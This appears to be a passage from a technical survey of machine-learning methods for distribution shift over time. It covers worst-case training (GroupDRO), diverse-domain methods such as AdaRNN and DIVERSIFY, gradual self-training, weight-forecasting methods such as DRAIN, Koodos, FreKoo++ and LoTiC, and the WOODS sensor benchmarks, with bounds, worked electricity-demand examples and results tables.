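Weighting can only recombine distributions that have already occurred. To follow a trend beyond the training range, a method has to model the change itself. Pham, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Non-stationary Domain Generalization*, assume that some mechanism turns each period's distribution into the next. The learner picks a candidate mechanism $M$ from a set $\mathcal{M}$, fits it to the past transitions, and trains a separate model for each future period on the data that $M$ generates. Their bound on the average error over the coming periods has this form:

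$$\text{future error} \le \text{error on generated past data} + c\,D_{src}(M) + \text{complexity terms} + \text{sampling terms}$$

$D_{src}(M)$ is the average distance between the real past distributions and those that $M$ generates, and $c$ is a constant that depends on the largest possible loss. The learner can reduce this misfit but does not have the same control over the complexity terms. One of them is the largest amount, over all candidate mechanisms in $\mathcal{M}$, by which the misfit on future transitions exceeds the misfit on past ones. Pham and colleagues point out that a good choice of $\mathcal{M}$ makes this term small, but checking that requires knowing the future distributions.

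The complexity terms thus take the place that $\lambda$ has in the bound for a fixed gap. If a cloud of points has rotated by 5 degrees in every training period, the rule "rotate by 5 degrees" fits the past with zero misfit. The model this rule produces for the next period is excellent if the rotation continues, but may be badly wrong if the rotation stops or reverses.

The interleaved-points argument also applies to forecasting. Two futures can follow the same past and have the same inputs but opposite outcomes. Any method trained on that past makes the same predictions in both, so its two error rates sum to 1. A forecasting method does not even have the unlabelled target data available in domain adaptation. To rule out one of the futures, it needs an assumption about how the distribution changes, and the evidence for that assumption may have to come from outside the series, such as the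 number of households that have ordered batteries for next year.

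## Worst-case training and diverse training data: the argument and its tests

Worst-case training, also called distributionally robust optimisation, defines a set of distributions the data might change into and trains a model for the one on which it performs worst, without predicting which change will occur. Another strategy is to make the training data as varied as possible, in the hope that a model that copes with many past distributions will also cope with a new one. Papers on time series use the phrase "worst case" for both, although they solve different problems.

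### Minimising the largest loss

For a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of possible distributions, worst-case training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}[\ell(\theta; (x,y))]$$

The result depends heavily on the choice of $\mathcal{Q}$. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa et al. (2019) assume that every training example has a domain label. Their method, GroupDRO, takes $\mathcal{Q}$ to be the set of all mixtures $\sum_g q_g P_g$ of the training domains $P_g$, where the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the losses on its domains, so it never exceeds the largest of them. GroupDRO therefore minimises the largest training-domain loss.

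Suppose a model can output only one number, a forecast of the evening peak in electricity demand, and its loss is the squared error. The peak was 10, 11 and 14 gigawatts in the three training years.

| Training | Forecast | Loss, year 1 | Loss, year 2 | Loss, year 3 | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 11.67 | 2.78 | 0.44 | 5.44 | 2.89 | 5.44 |
| Worst-case | 12 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

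GroupDRO reaches the second row by reweighting the domains. It starts with equal weights, multiplies each by $e^{\eta R_g}$, where $R_g$ is the current loss on domain $g$ and $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales them to sum to 1. It then updates the model, counting each example in proportion to its domain's weight. With $\eta = 0.1$ and the ERM forecast as the starting point, the weights go from one third each to 0.32, 0.26 and 0.42, and the best forecast under these weights is 11.94. Further rounds bring the weights to ½, 0 and ½ and the forecast to 12. Ordinary training with these final weights held fixed would give the same forecast. For neural networks, whose loss is not convex, Sagawa and colleagues show that there may be no fixed weights that reproduce the worst-case solution.

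A domain can also be hard because it is noisy. If the peak in year 2 varied randomly around 11 with a variance of 10, the worst-case forecast would be 11, with losses of 1, 10 and 9. This forecast would miss the year 3 peak by 3 gigawatts in order to minimise the year 2 loss, which no forecast can bring below 10. A few months of lockdowns or outages in a training series could have the same effect.

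Large networks raise another difficulty because they can fit every training example. All the training losses then go to zero, leaving no hardest domain to receive extra weight. Sagawa and colleagues found this when classifying hair as blond or dark in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people were men. ERM and GroupDRO both got 41.1% right on the worst-performing combination of hair colour and gender. GroupDRO did better only when they stopped training early or penalised large weights heavily. With both methods tuned, GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy was 88.9%, against 47.8% for ERM, but its average accuracy was 2 points lower. On bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, worst-group accuracy was 91.4% for GroupDRO and 63.7% for ERM.

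These gains are large, but the shift fits the assumptions exactly. The test data contained the same groups as the training data, and Sagawa and colleagues chose the settings by accuracy on the worst group of a validation set. When a time series keeps changing, there is no validation data from the future to choose settings with.

### Why a later period falls outside the set

Worst-case training does not help with a steady trend, because the trend takes the future outside every mixture of past years, as the bound for several training domains showed. If the evening peak was 10, 11 and 12 gigawatts in three training years and will be 13 next year, ERM and worst-case training both forecast 11. A model that receives last week's demand as an input may follow the rise because of that input, but the worst-case objective does not contribute.

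GroupDRO suits a future that contains familiar conditions in new proportions, such as a summer with twice the usual number of hot days.

Widening the set of outcomes that worst-case training guards against can make the forecast ignore a trend. Suppose peak demand is 12 gigawatts this year, the trend points to 13 next year, and we want protection against any peak between 9 and 15. The forecast with the smallest worst-case error is 12, which predicts no change. A set from 12 to 14 would give 13, but choosing it requires knowing in advance that demand will rise.

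Allowing for concept drift makes the predictor even more conservative. If each extra degree on a hot evening has added 0.4 gigawatts, and the set allows the effect to lie anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, the worst-case solution gives temperature a weight of zero. Sagawa and colleagues warn that broad sets can produce "overly pessimistic models" that prepare for implausible distributions, and they used mixtures of known groups to avoid this. For a series with a trend, a narrow set therefore omits the future and a wide one makes the predictor discard useful relations, unless someone knows enough about the drift to shape the set accordingly.

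### AdaRNN: cutting the past into dissimilar periods

Methods that aim for diversity don't specify the future at all. They look for the largest differences within the training data and teach the model to work across them. AdaRNN, the forecasting method of Du and colleagues, does this in two stages. The first is the search for the most dissimilar consecutive periods $D_1, \dots, D_K$, which solves

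$$\max_{K}\ \max_{n_1,\dots,n_K}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \neq j} d(D_i, D_j)$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two distributions and $n_1,\dots,n_K$ mark the boundaries. The ten equal parts of the training series leave nine possible cuts. The algorithm makes the cut that leaves the two sides most different, keeps it, and looks for the next. Du and colleagues justify the choice by the principle of maximum entropy: with no information about the test data, they prefer the split that assumes the least similarity between periods.

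The second stage trains a recurrent neural network, which updates an internal state at each step of a sequence. The training loss is the average prediction error plus a penalty for differences between the internal states in different periods. The network first trains without the penalty. The algorithm then adds it, giving more weight to steps where the difference between two periods has grown since the last pass through the data.

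Du and colleagues tested AdaRNN on later data, which is the relevant test for drift. For a household's electricity use, they trained on December 2006 to April 2009 and tested on February to November 2010. AdaRNN's error was 0.077, against 0.093 for the same kind of network without matching and 0.079 for a Transformer, a network that processes all time steps in parallel. For share prices, with training data from 2007–2014 and test data from 2017–2019, AdaRNN raised the correlation between forecasts and outcomes from 0.106 to 0.115. Simpler matching of the network's final output, using DANN's adversarial loss, left the correlation at 0.106. In another comparison with only two periods, splitting the data into the most dissimilar periods gave a lower error than splitting it at random or into similar periods.

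Training on dissimilar periods helped on later data, but only modestly compared with the best alternatives, and each dataset has only one test period. The theory behind AdaRNN assumes that $P(y|x)$ stays fixed and treats all test data as a single new period, so it doesn't account for drift during the test. If demand has been rising, matching early and late periods removes features that differ between them, which may include those that would reveal the rise.

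### DIVERSIFY: inferring domains and aligning them

AdaRNN's periods are consecutive, but a distribution may also recur, or differ between people recorded on the same day. The gesture-recognition method of Lu and colleagues, called DIVERSIFY, allows for this by assigning each short window of data to a latent domain. It works as follows:

1. It cuts each recording into windows of fixed length. For the muscle-sensor data, a window has 200 readings from each of eight sensors, and neighbouring windows overlap by half. Each window belongs to exactly one latent domain.
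2. It trains the feature extractor on pseudo domain-class labels, which combine the window's current latent domain $d'$ with its true class $y$ as $s = d' \times C + y$, where $C$ is the number of classes. With six gestures and three latent domains there are 18 such labels, and gesture 4 in domain 2 (counting domains from 0) gets the label 16. In the first round, every window is in domain 0.
3. It reassigns the windows to domains. It computes a centre for each latent domain in the feature space, moves every window to the nearest centre, recomputes the centres and assigns the windows again. A classifier then learns to predict the new domains, which pushes them apart. Meanwhile a gradient reversal layer removes information about the gesture, since otherwise the "domains" might simply be the gestures.
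4. It aligns the inferred domains with one another as DANN aligns known ones.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until training converges. Steps 3 and 4 change only the last few layers, so most of the network learns from the combined labels of step 2. Lu and colleagues report that leaving out either half of those labels lowers accuracy.

They describe the result of step 3 as the "worst-case" distribution scenario, and it differs from GroupDRO's in what the maximisation changes:

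| Method | Where the domains come from | Meaning of "worst case" | What training then reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | Known labels | The domain with the largest loss | The loss on that domain |
| AdaRNN | A search for boundaries in time | The most dissimilar periods | Average loss, and differences between periods |
| DIVERSIFY | Repeated grouping of windows | The most dissimilar groups of windows | Average loss, and differences between groups |

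A model does not necessarily predict the most dissimilar domains worst. In an electricity series, for example, winter and summer might form the most dissimilar split, yet a model might predict both equally well and make all its large errors on a few hot evenings. GroupDRO would give those evenings more weight if someone had labelled them, whereas DIVERSIFY would align winter with summer and give the hot evenings no special weight.

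### Does the bound support larger gaps?

Lu and colleagues support their design with an error bound, their Proposition 2.1, which extends the adaptation bound for one source and one target. Let $P_1, \dots, P_K$ be the latent domains with weights $\varphi_i$ that sum to 1, and let $Q$ be the unseen target. For every model $h$,

$$\varepsilon_Q(h) \le \lambda' + \sum_i \varphi_i\,\varepsilon_{P_i}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\min_{S \in \mathcal{O}} d(S, Q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{i,j} d(P_i, P_j)$$

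Here $d$ is the divergence from the earlier bound, and $\mathcal{O}$ is a set of distributions whose distance from the pooled training data is at most the largest gap between latent domains. The argument for step 3 is that a larger gap makes $\mathcal{O}$ larger, so it contains a distribution closer to the target and the third term shrinks. Step 4 reduces the last term.

But the same gap appears in both terms. Call it $G$, and let $D$ be the divergence between the pooled training data and the target. Starting from the pooled data and mixing in more and more of the target, one can move a distance $G$ towards the target, which leaves $D - G$, or nothing if $G$ is at least $D$. No route does better, because the divergence obeys the triangle inequality. The last two terms therefore add up to

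$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max(D, G)$$

When $D = 0.6$, this part of the bound is 0.3 if the gap between latent domains is 0.2 or 0.6, and 0.5 if the gap is 1.0. Enlarging the gap never lowers this part of the bound, and raises it once the gap exceeds $D$. If the weights $\varphi_i$ are the domains' shares of the data, $D$ does not depend on how the data is split, because the groups always add up to the same training set.

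A better argument for step 3 is that a random split produces groups that already look alike, so aligning them in step 4 would have no effect. A dissimilar split shows which features varied in the past, and step 4 suppresses them. This helps if the same features will vary in future and the prediction doesn't need them, but the proposition covers neither condition.

The remaining risk is in the term $\lambda'$, which Lu and colleagues set aside because it is "small in reality". In their proof, $\lambda'$ is the sum of two joint errors, one between the pooled training data and a member of $\mathcal{O}$ and one between that member and the target. It may well be small for people making the same gestures, but it is at least 0.2 in the earlier example of home batteries.

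### Results on new people

The main test of DIVERSIFY uses the muscle signals of 36 people making six gestures. Lu and colleagues divided the people into four groups of nine and tested on each group after training on the other three. They ran similar tests of activity recognition on three sets of motion-sensor recordings, USC-HAD, DSADS and PAMAP. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Test | ERM | GroupDRO | AdaRNN | DIVERSIFY |
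|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures, new people | 67.4 | 72.8 | 75.8 | 77.1 |
| USC-HAD, new people | 69.7 | 67.6 | 68.6 | 74.0 |
| DSADS, new people | 80.3 | 85.9 | 80.5 | 88.2 |
| PAMAP, new people | 77.1 | 76.0 | 70.4 | 80.8 |
| New sensor position | 30.6 | 24.3 | – | 37.4 |
| Training on one person only | 50.2 | 50.8 | – | 61.7 |

DIVERSIFY has the highest average in every row. GroupDRO beats ERM on the gestures but is worse in three other rows, including by 6 points for a new sensor position. The last row most supports the idea of latent domains. It uses data from one person, so GroupDRO has no known groups to weight, yet splitting that person's recordings raised accuracy by 11.5 points.

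DIVERSIFY's margins are less certain than they look, because Lu and colleagues tuned the number of latent domains on out-of-distribution performance. In *HAROOD* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2025), a later benchmark of 16 other methods on sensor data, choosing settings by their results on the test domain instead of on held-out training data raised accuracy by nearly 2 points. A gain of that size could account for DIVERSIFY's 1.3-point lead over AdaRNN on the gestures, but not its 9.7-point lead over ERM.

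More importantly for drift, all the test sets in the table differ from the training data by person or sensor position, and none consists of later recordings from the same people. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *DIVERSIFY*, an extended version of the work, that shifts within one person's data are hard to mark by hand. Their method found more than one latent domain in a single person's walking data. Finding such groups in past recordings does not show that the model will work on the same person next month.

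The HAROOD benchmark comes closer with a test that cuts the gesture recordings into four consecutive segments and holds out each in turn. With windows of 200 readings, ERM reached 72.8%, GroupDRO 74.4% and Fish, which aligns the gradients of different domains, 79.0%. With windows of 500, GroupDRO scored slightly below ERM. In three of the four rounds, however, some training data come from after the held-out segment, so the model interpolates. The benchmark's 16 methods do not include DIVERSIFY, although two of its three authors had worked on that method, and its overview of earlier work lists no test of DIVERSIFY across time.

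### Other ways to find and use latent domains

As in DIVERSIFY, Wu and colleagues describe a whole series as a weighted sum of latent domains, and they let the number of domains range from 1 to the number of time points. At the upper limit, every time point is its own domain, and one time point gives no information about the next. The weighted sum also drops the order of the domains. A series that moved steadily from one regime to another can have the same weights as one that switched back and forth between them, although the two suggest different futures.

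Data can also be split into domains by criteria other than dissimilar inputs. *ZIN* (2022), a study of invariant learning without known domains, describes environmental inference for invariant learning. This method trains a model with ERM that picks up the biases of the pooled data, uses the model to infer domains, and then applies invariant learning to them. It targets misleading relations more directly, but still infers the domains only from past data.

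Researchers also disagree about what to do with latent domains once they have found them. Alignment removes the information that separates the domains. *What's in a Latent?* (2025), which works on images, instead infers pseudo-domains and appends a description of each to the input features, so that the classifier can take the domain into account. In a control experiment with true domain labels, this improved on the strongest baseline by 3% on photographs and drawings of office and household objects. For a series in which level or season matters, keeping such information seems safer than removing it. However, the descriptions come from domains in the training data, so a new regime would have no description of its own.

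### Varied data and ordinary training

Diverse training domains might help without any special method. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that large shifts among the training domains bring even ERM closer to the invariant predictor. In one of their examples, which resembles that of Arjovsky and colleagues, one input causes the outcome and another is a noisy effect of it. The outcome's noise variance is 1, and the effect's noise variance differs between domains. By their approximate formula, ERM gives the effect a weight of 0.36 when the effect's noise variance is 1, 2 and 3 in three domains, and 0.10 when it runs from 1 to 30 in thirty domains.

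However, thirty identical domains with a variance of 30 would reduce the weight to 0.03, even with no shift among them. ERM ignores domain labels, so differences between domains can affect it only through the pooled data. In this example, the benefit comes from making the effect a poorer predictor on average.

The classification experiment can be read the same way. Zheng and Teng used ColoredMNIST, in which a network sorts images of handwritten digits into two classes and the digit's colour is a misleading clue. The colour contradicts the class in 90% of the test images. When it did so in 10% of the images in one training domain and 20% in the other, ERM classified 28.3% of the test images correctly. With 10% and 50%, it classified 49.5% correctly. A quarter of the class labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape can predict the label at most 75% of the time. Colour alone is right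 in 85% of the pooled training images in the first case and 70% in the second, so shape is the better guide only in the second.

Alongside this gain, accuracy on data like the first training domain fell from 83.6% to 76.3%, and the mean over the three domains barely changed, from 63.7% to 64.0%. Swapping the colours changed ERM's accuracy on the test domain by 27 points, so ERM still used colour.

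IRM, which does use domain labels, benefited more from the larger shift. Its accuracy on the test domain rose from 15.2% to 57.4%, and it went from 13 points behind ERM to 8 points ahead. The data are all synthetic, and Zheng and Teng note that the degree of shift in real training data is usually unknown.

For a time series, their result is a reason to include training data from periods in which a misleading relation broke down. For example, ERM may learn to rely less on the hour of day if its electricity data covers the spread of home batteries, but not if the data ends before the batteries arrive, even if it includes varied weather.

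*When Shift Happens* (2026) offers another explanation for ERM's good results, hidden confounding, in which unmeasured factors that change between domains affect both inputs and outcomes. It reports that using all available inputs, including ones that do not cause the outcome, improves performance on new distributions. For example, yesterday's noon demand does not cause today's, but it helps indicate how many households own batteries. A method that discards this input because its distribution has changed would lose one of the forecaster's few signs that battery ownership is changing.

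## Experiments in which the researcher sets the path of the drift

Worst-case training and varied training data prepare a model for change without predicting what the change will be. Other methods try to follow the change from step to step, and researchers often test these first on data they have altered by a fixed rule. They divide a dataset, such as two interlocking half-moons of points or images of handwritten digits, into a sequence of domains and rotate each domain further than the one before, for example by another 18 degrees. They then train the model on the early domains and test it on later ones to see whether the method can follow even a regular change.

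### Passing labels along small steps

In gradual domain adaptation, outcomes are available only for the first domain, but every later domain supplies inputs. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, analysed a simple method for this setting, gradual self-training:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled first domain.
2. Let it classify the unlabelled examples of the next domain. Its answers serve as pseudo-labels.
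3. Train a new classifier on these examples and their pseudo-labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each further domain.

A rotation of a few degrees leaves most examples on the correct side of the old boundary, so most pseudo-labels are right and the new classifier can place its boundary between the classes in their new position. A rotation of 55 degrees moves many examples across the old boundary, so self-training uses many wrong labels.

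Kumar and colleagues tested this on 50,000 images of digits. The labelled images were rotated by 0 to 5 degrees, the unlabelled ones by 5 to 60, and the target images by 55 to 60. Each image appeared at only one angle, so the method could not track a single image as it turned. They also tested classification by gender on American school-yearbook portraits, with labelled portraits from 1905–1935 and target portraits from 1969–1973. The table gives percentage accuracy on the target.

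| Training | Rotated digits | Yearbook portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled first domain only | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| Self-training on the target directly | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data, pooled | 38.0 | 78.9 |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9 | 83.8 |

The order of the domains was essential for the digits, since the pooled method used the same intermediate images and gained little. For the portraits, where the drift was historical and not set by the researcher, the gain over direct adaptation was 7 points, compared with 55 for the digits. However, the portraits' higher starting accuracy also left less room for improvement.

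Gradual self-training also needs regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. The pseudo-labels are the classifier's own predictions, so without regularisation it can fit them perfectly without moving its decision boundary. In a separate run on the digits, accuracy was 83.8% with regularisation and 45.8% without it. Using the classifier's probabilities as pseudo-labels, instead of its predicted classes, reduced accuracy to 44.1%.

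Gradual self-training needs individual examples to change in small steps, not just the overall distribution. In another test, Kumar and colleagues kept the same first and last domains but built the intermediate ones by mixing images from both, with a rising share of images rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. The distribution still changed gradually, but each image came from either the first or the last domain. Gradual self-training reached 33.5%, no better than direct adaptation. Data on individual households might behave like this, because a household's demand changes abruptly when it buys a battery, while the share of households with batteries grows slowly.

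The method also can't detect a change that doesn't affect the inputs. In the earlier example of home batteries, the weather on mild, sunny noons looks the same as last year, so each updated classifier learns the same outdated answer for those noons from the one before it.

### How the guarantee weakens with each step

Kumar and colleagues proved a bound on a loss that lies between 0 and 1 and is never below the error rate. With unlimited unlabelled data, and a loss of $\alpha_0$ on the first domain, the loss after $T$ steps is at most

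$$\left(\frac{2}{1-\rho R}\right)^{T+1}\alpha_0$$

Here $\rho$ is the furthest any example in a class moves in one step, and $1/R$ is the margin the classifier is trained to keep between its boundary and the data. The bound requires $\rho$ to be smaller than this margin and the class proportions to stay fixed. Even for tiny steps the factor is about 2. A starting loss of 0.01 gives a limit of about 0.64 after five steps, and after six steps the limit exceeds 1 and is no longer useful.

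This growth can actually occur. Kumar and colleagues constructed a sequence of domains in which the loss doubles every two steps until it reaches 0.5. They also showed that a single round of self-training on an unchanged distribution can double the loss, so frequent updates during a stable period carry a risk. The alternatives can still be worse, since in another of their examples the original classifier and direct adaptation both get every case wrong after two steps.

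Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the multiplication by addition. For an error rate $\varepsilon_0$ on the first domain and $n$ unlabelled examples per step, their bound is

$$\varepsilon_T \le \varepsilon_0 + O\left(T\Delta + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}\right) + \tilde{O}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the average distance between consecutive domains, so $T\Delta$ is the length of the whole path. The term $T/\sqrt{n}$ is the sampling error that accumulates as each classifier learns from the last. Ignoring constants, with 10,000 examples per step it is 0.1 after ten steps and 1 after a hundred. In *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023), which presents the same kind of bound, the final term reflects the total of $nT$ examples along the path.

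If the first and last domains are fixed, the bound implies a best number of steps. Wang and colleagues found one on rotated digits, digits with shifted colours, the yearbook portraits and a table of forest data, where the target error fell and then rose as they added steps. A series that keeps drifting has no last domain, so its path keeps getting longer and the bound eventually guarantees nothing. The distance $\Delta$ also includes changes in outcomes, which unlabelled data do not reveal.

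Stronger assumptions can stop the error from accumulating. *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Saberi, Najafi and colleagues, 2024) combines pseudo-labels with worst-case training over nearby distributions. In one example, the two classes are round clouds of standard deviation $\sigma$ on opposite sides of a midpoint, each at least a distance $L$ from it. If the distribution never moves by more than $L/3$ in a step, the error stays below $e^{-L^2/(18\sigma^2)}$ after any number of steps. For $L = 10\sigma$, this bound is 0.4%. The limit on step size prevents the clouds from swapping places between two observations, a change that unlabelled data could not reveal. If the method does not use the fact that the classes are round clouds, the bound on its error can grow exponentially again.

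Newer work such as *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025) still breaks a large shift into small steps, and some of this research studies how to generate intermediate domains where none exist. In a time series, intermediate domains don't need to be generated, but data from each one become available only after its period has begun.

### Gradient interpolation

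Unlike gradual domain adaptation, temporal domain generalisation has outcomes for every past domain, but it has to produce the model for the next period in advance. Nasery, Thakur and colleagues (2021), in *Training for the Future*, start from a network $F(x,t)$ that takes the time $t$ as an additional input. Such a network can fit every training period and still behave arbitrarily afterwards, so they add a second term to the loss:

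$$\ell(y, F(x,t)) + \lambda \max_{|\delta|<\Delta}\ \ell\left(y,\ F(x,t-\delta) + \delta\,\frac{\partial F(x,t-\delta)}{\partial t}\right)$$

The added term extends the network's output at a nearby time $t-\delta$ to time $t$ in a straight line along its slope, and measures the error against the true outcome. Training uses the $\delta$ within a window $\Delta$ that gives the largest error. Suppose midday electricity demand was 12, 11 and 10 gigawatts in three successive years. A curve that is flat at each year and drops in between fits all three values, but extending it from year 2 gives 11 for year 3, an error of 1 gigawatt. A straight line with a slope of −1 also fits all three values without this error, and it forecasts 9 for year 4.

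Nasery and colleagues illustrate the effect with an outcome and several clues, all yes-or-no. The first clue agrees with the outcome in 60%, 70% and 80% of cases at three training times, and in 90% at the test time. A second agrees in 60% throughout. Each of the other clues is right in 99% of cases at one time and useless at all others. An ordinary network relied on these temporary clues and reached 99% accuracy in training but 49.5% in the test. A simple penalty on any change over time gave 47.4%, since a heavy penalty also suppresses the useful trend. Gradient interpolation reached 70.9%, but copying the first clue would have been right in 90% of test cases, so the method recovered only part of the trend.

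Its purpose is also limited, because Nasery and colleagues had in mind systems that retrain regularly, for example every 48 hours, and they assume that little changes between training runs.

### Forecasting the network's weights

Because the best classifier can change from period to period, *Temporal Domain Generalization with Drift-Aware Dynamic Neural Networks* (Bai, Ling and Zhao, 2022) treats its weights as a time series. In the paper's method, DRAIN, a recurrent network generates the weights of a classifier for the first domain, and training adjusts them to that domain's data. The recurrent network then takes these weights and its own memory as input and generates weights for the second domain, and so on. After the last training domain, it runs one more step to generate a classifier for a period without data.

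DRAIN moves in discrete steps. *Continuous Temporal Domain Generalization* (2024) introduced Koodos, which describes the weights as a process in continuous time and can therefore handle periods at irregular intervals. It learns a Koopman operator, which is a linear rule for a complicated process after a change of variables. FreKoo++, the method of Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FreKoo++*, compresses the weights into a short vector $z$ and writes its path as a sum of waves that can grow or fade:

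$$z(t) = \text{Re}\sum_{k} a_k\, e^{(\sigma_k + i\omega_k)t}$$

Here $\omega_k$ is the frequency of a wave, $\sigma_k$ its rate of growth or decay, and $a_k$ its size. The method continues the slow, persistent waves into the future and holds the fast or fading ones at their last observed value, treating them as noise.

Yu and colleagues compared the methods in two kinds of rotation test. In the short test, the half-moons turn by 18 degrees per domain, with nine domains for training and one for testing. The digits turn by 15 degrees per domain, with four domains for training and one for testing. In the long test, both turn by 18 degrees per unit of time, with 35 irregularly spaced domains for training and the next 15 for testing. The table gives error rates in per cent.

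| Method | Half-moons, short | Digits, short | Half-moons, long | Digits, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on all training domains | 22.4 | 18.6 | 13.5 | 6.6 |
| Latest training domain only | 14.9 | 17.2 | 55.7 | 74.2 |
| IRM | – | – | 15.6 | 8.6 |
| Gradient interpolation | 3.5 | 7.7 | – | – |
| DRAIN | 3.2 | 7.5 | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| Koodos | 1.3 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| FreKoo++ | 0.9 | 5.5 | 1.3 | 3.8 |

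Every method that models the change does much better than ERM when predicting one step ahead. Over 15 steps, DRAIN's error on the half-moons is above 50%, which is worse than random guessing, so accuracy at the next step is a poor guide to accuracy at later ones. IRM, which is designed to find a relation that is the same in every domain, does slightly worse than ERM.

ERM did much better on the digits in the long test than in the short one, although it had to cover 15 future domains instead of one. The digits make a full turn every 20 units of time, so the training period covers about one and three-quarter turns and includes every test angle. The long test therefore resembles a seasonal series more than a series with a trend. This helps methods that recognise the cycle, and it also helps ERM, which has trained on digits at all angles.

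According to the theory behind FreKoo++, if no wave grows over time, a mistake in the learned speed adds an error proportional to the length of the forecast. A model that has learned 17 degrees per step instead of 18 is off by 1 degree after one step and by 15 degrees after fifteen. If the method mistakenly learns growing waves, the error can increase exponentially.

### LoTiC and large pretrained networks

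Forecasting weights becomes difficult for large networks because they have so many. A common way to adapt such a network is to keep its pretrained weights fixed and add to them a small trainable adapter, the product $BA$ of two thin matrices. Even this adapter has 225,026 trainable weights, including the final prediction layer, for a language model with 66 million parameters. In *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2026) change the adapter to $BF_tA$, where only the small matrix $F_t$ varies over time. Their method, LoTiC, adds 1,152 weights for this model, while the versions of DRAIN, Koodos and FreKoo (the predecessor of FreKoo++) that forecast the whole adapter need over 100 million.

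Cai and colleagues made 20 domains, each rotated 18 degrees further than the last, trained on the first 15 and tested on the other five. They chose settings using validation data from the training domains only and averaged three runs. Their comparison also includes PromptTDG, which forecasts learned inputs to a fixed network, and TEA, which combines models fine-tuned on different periods. The table again gives error rates in per cent and the number of parameters in the pretrained network.

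| Method | Half-moons, 66 million | Half-moons, 8 billion | Digits, 86 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 18.5 | 21.8 | 20.0 |
| Latest training domain only | 12.7 | 12.7 | 45.9 |
| DRAIN | 21.4 | Out of memory | 61.8 |
| Koodos | 11.9 | Out of memory | 61.3 |
| FreKoo | 11.8 | Out of memory | 28.7 |
| PromptTDG | 25.9 | 23.4 | 19.1 |
| TEA | 21.8 | 17.3 | 18.7 |
| LoTiC | 0.6 | 0.9 | 8.6 |

LoTiC's accuracy on the half-moons was above 97% for all three network sizes, including 97.6% for a network with 600 million parameters. Koodos fitted the training domains equally well and was still accurate one step ahead, but after that its decision boundary almost stopped turning.

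The older methods' poor scores are compatible with their good results in the tests of Yu and colleagues, where the half-moon classifier had only 2,751 weights and the methods saw 35 domains. Here, they had to find the rule in 15 snapshots of an adapter about 80 times larger. On the digits, all three did worse than ERM, which ignores time. So even when the data drift regularly, a method may not find a regular path in the weights.

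The five test domains, at 270 to 342 degrees, also lie between training angles, since the last training domain is at 252 degrees and the first, at 0, is only 18 degrees beyond the last test domain. This may have helped methods such as ERM.

### The assumption that a constant rotation supplies

The impossibility results for unlabelled data and for forecasting mean that a method must assume something about how the distribution changes. In the rotation tests, the researcher makes that assumption true by continuing the same rotation in the test domains.

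LoTiC's default form for the changing matrix matches this design closely. It is $F_t = \exp(tW)$, which means that $F_{t+1} = \exp(W)F_t$: the same linear transformation applies at every step. With

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\theta \\ \theta & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

that transformation is a rotation by the angle $\theta$. The matrix acts on the network's weights, so it need not copy the rotation of the data, but a form that can express constant rotation has an advantage on data that rotate constantly. Cai and colleagues state that their theory covers "coherent physical, social, or semantic evolution" and leaves out arbitrary changes between domains. Bai and colleagues likewise assume that the drift follows some pattern.

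The guarantee for gradual self-training requires each step of the drift to be small, but the steps can go in any direction, so the rotation may slow down or reverse as long as the method keeps receiving new inputs. Weight forecasting receives no new inputs after training and depends on the pattern of drift continuing.

Suppose a boundary has turned by 18 degrees in every training period. If the rotation continues, a perfect extrapolation is right in the next period, and the model from the last training period is 18 degrees off. If the rotation stops, the last model remains right, while the extrapolated boundary is 18 degrees off one period ahead and 90 degrees off five periods ahead. If the rotation reverses, the extrapolation is 36 degrees off after one period and the last model is 18 degrees off.

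Suppose the drift continues with probability $p$ and otherwise stops. One step ahead, the expected error is $18(1-p)$ degrees with extrapolation and $18p$ degrees without it, so extrapolation is better only if $p$ is above one half. In the rotation tests, the researcher sets $p$ to 1. For a real series such as electricity demand, $p$ can be estimated only from dated records of how often past changes continued.

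## Benchmarks on sensor recordings and synthetic signals

In the rotation tests, the researcher chooses how the data changes, but recordings of sleep, movement or speech differ for reasons nobody planned, such as a new machine or an unfamiliar person. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues built most of WOODS from such recordings, and compared ERM with eight other training methods on seven real datasets and three synthetic ones.

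### The real datasets and their gaps

The table gives ERM's scores on the real datasets. They are percentages of correct answers, except for electricity, which is scored by forecasting error, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Task | Domains | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | Sleep stage from brain signals | 5 recording machines | 75.1 | 62.8 |
| SEDFx | Sleep stage from brain signals | 4 age groups | 72.5 | 67.3 |
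| PCL | Imagined movement from brain signals | 3 research groups | 73.6 | 64.3 |
| HHAR | Activity from motion sensors | 5 phones and watches | 93.4 | 84.4 |
| LSA64 | Signed words from video | 5 sets of signers | 86.6 | 53.4 |
| IEMOCAP | Emotion in conversation | 11 kinds of change in a speaker's emotion | 69.1 | 57.7 |
| AusElec | Electricity demand | 13 months and holidays | 232 | 397 |

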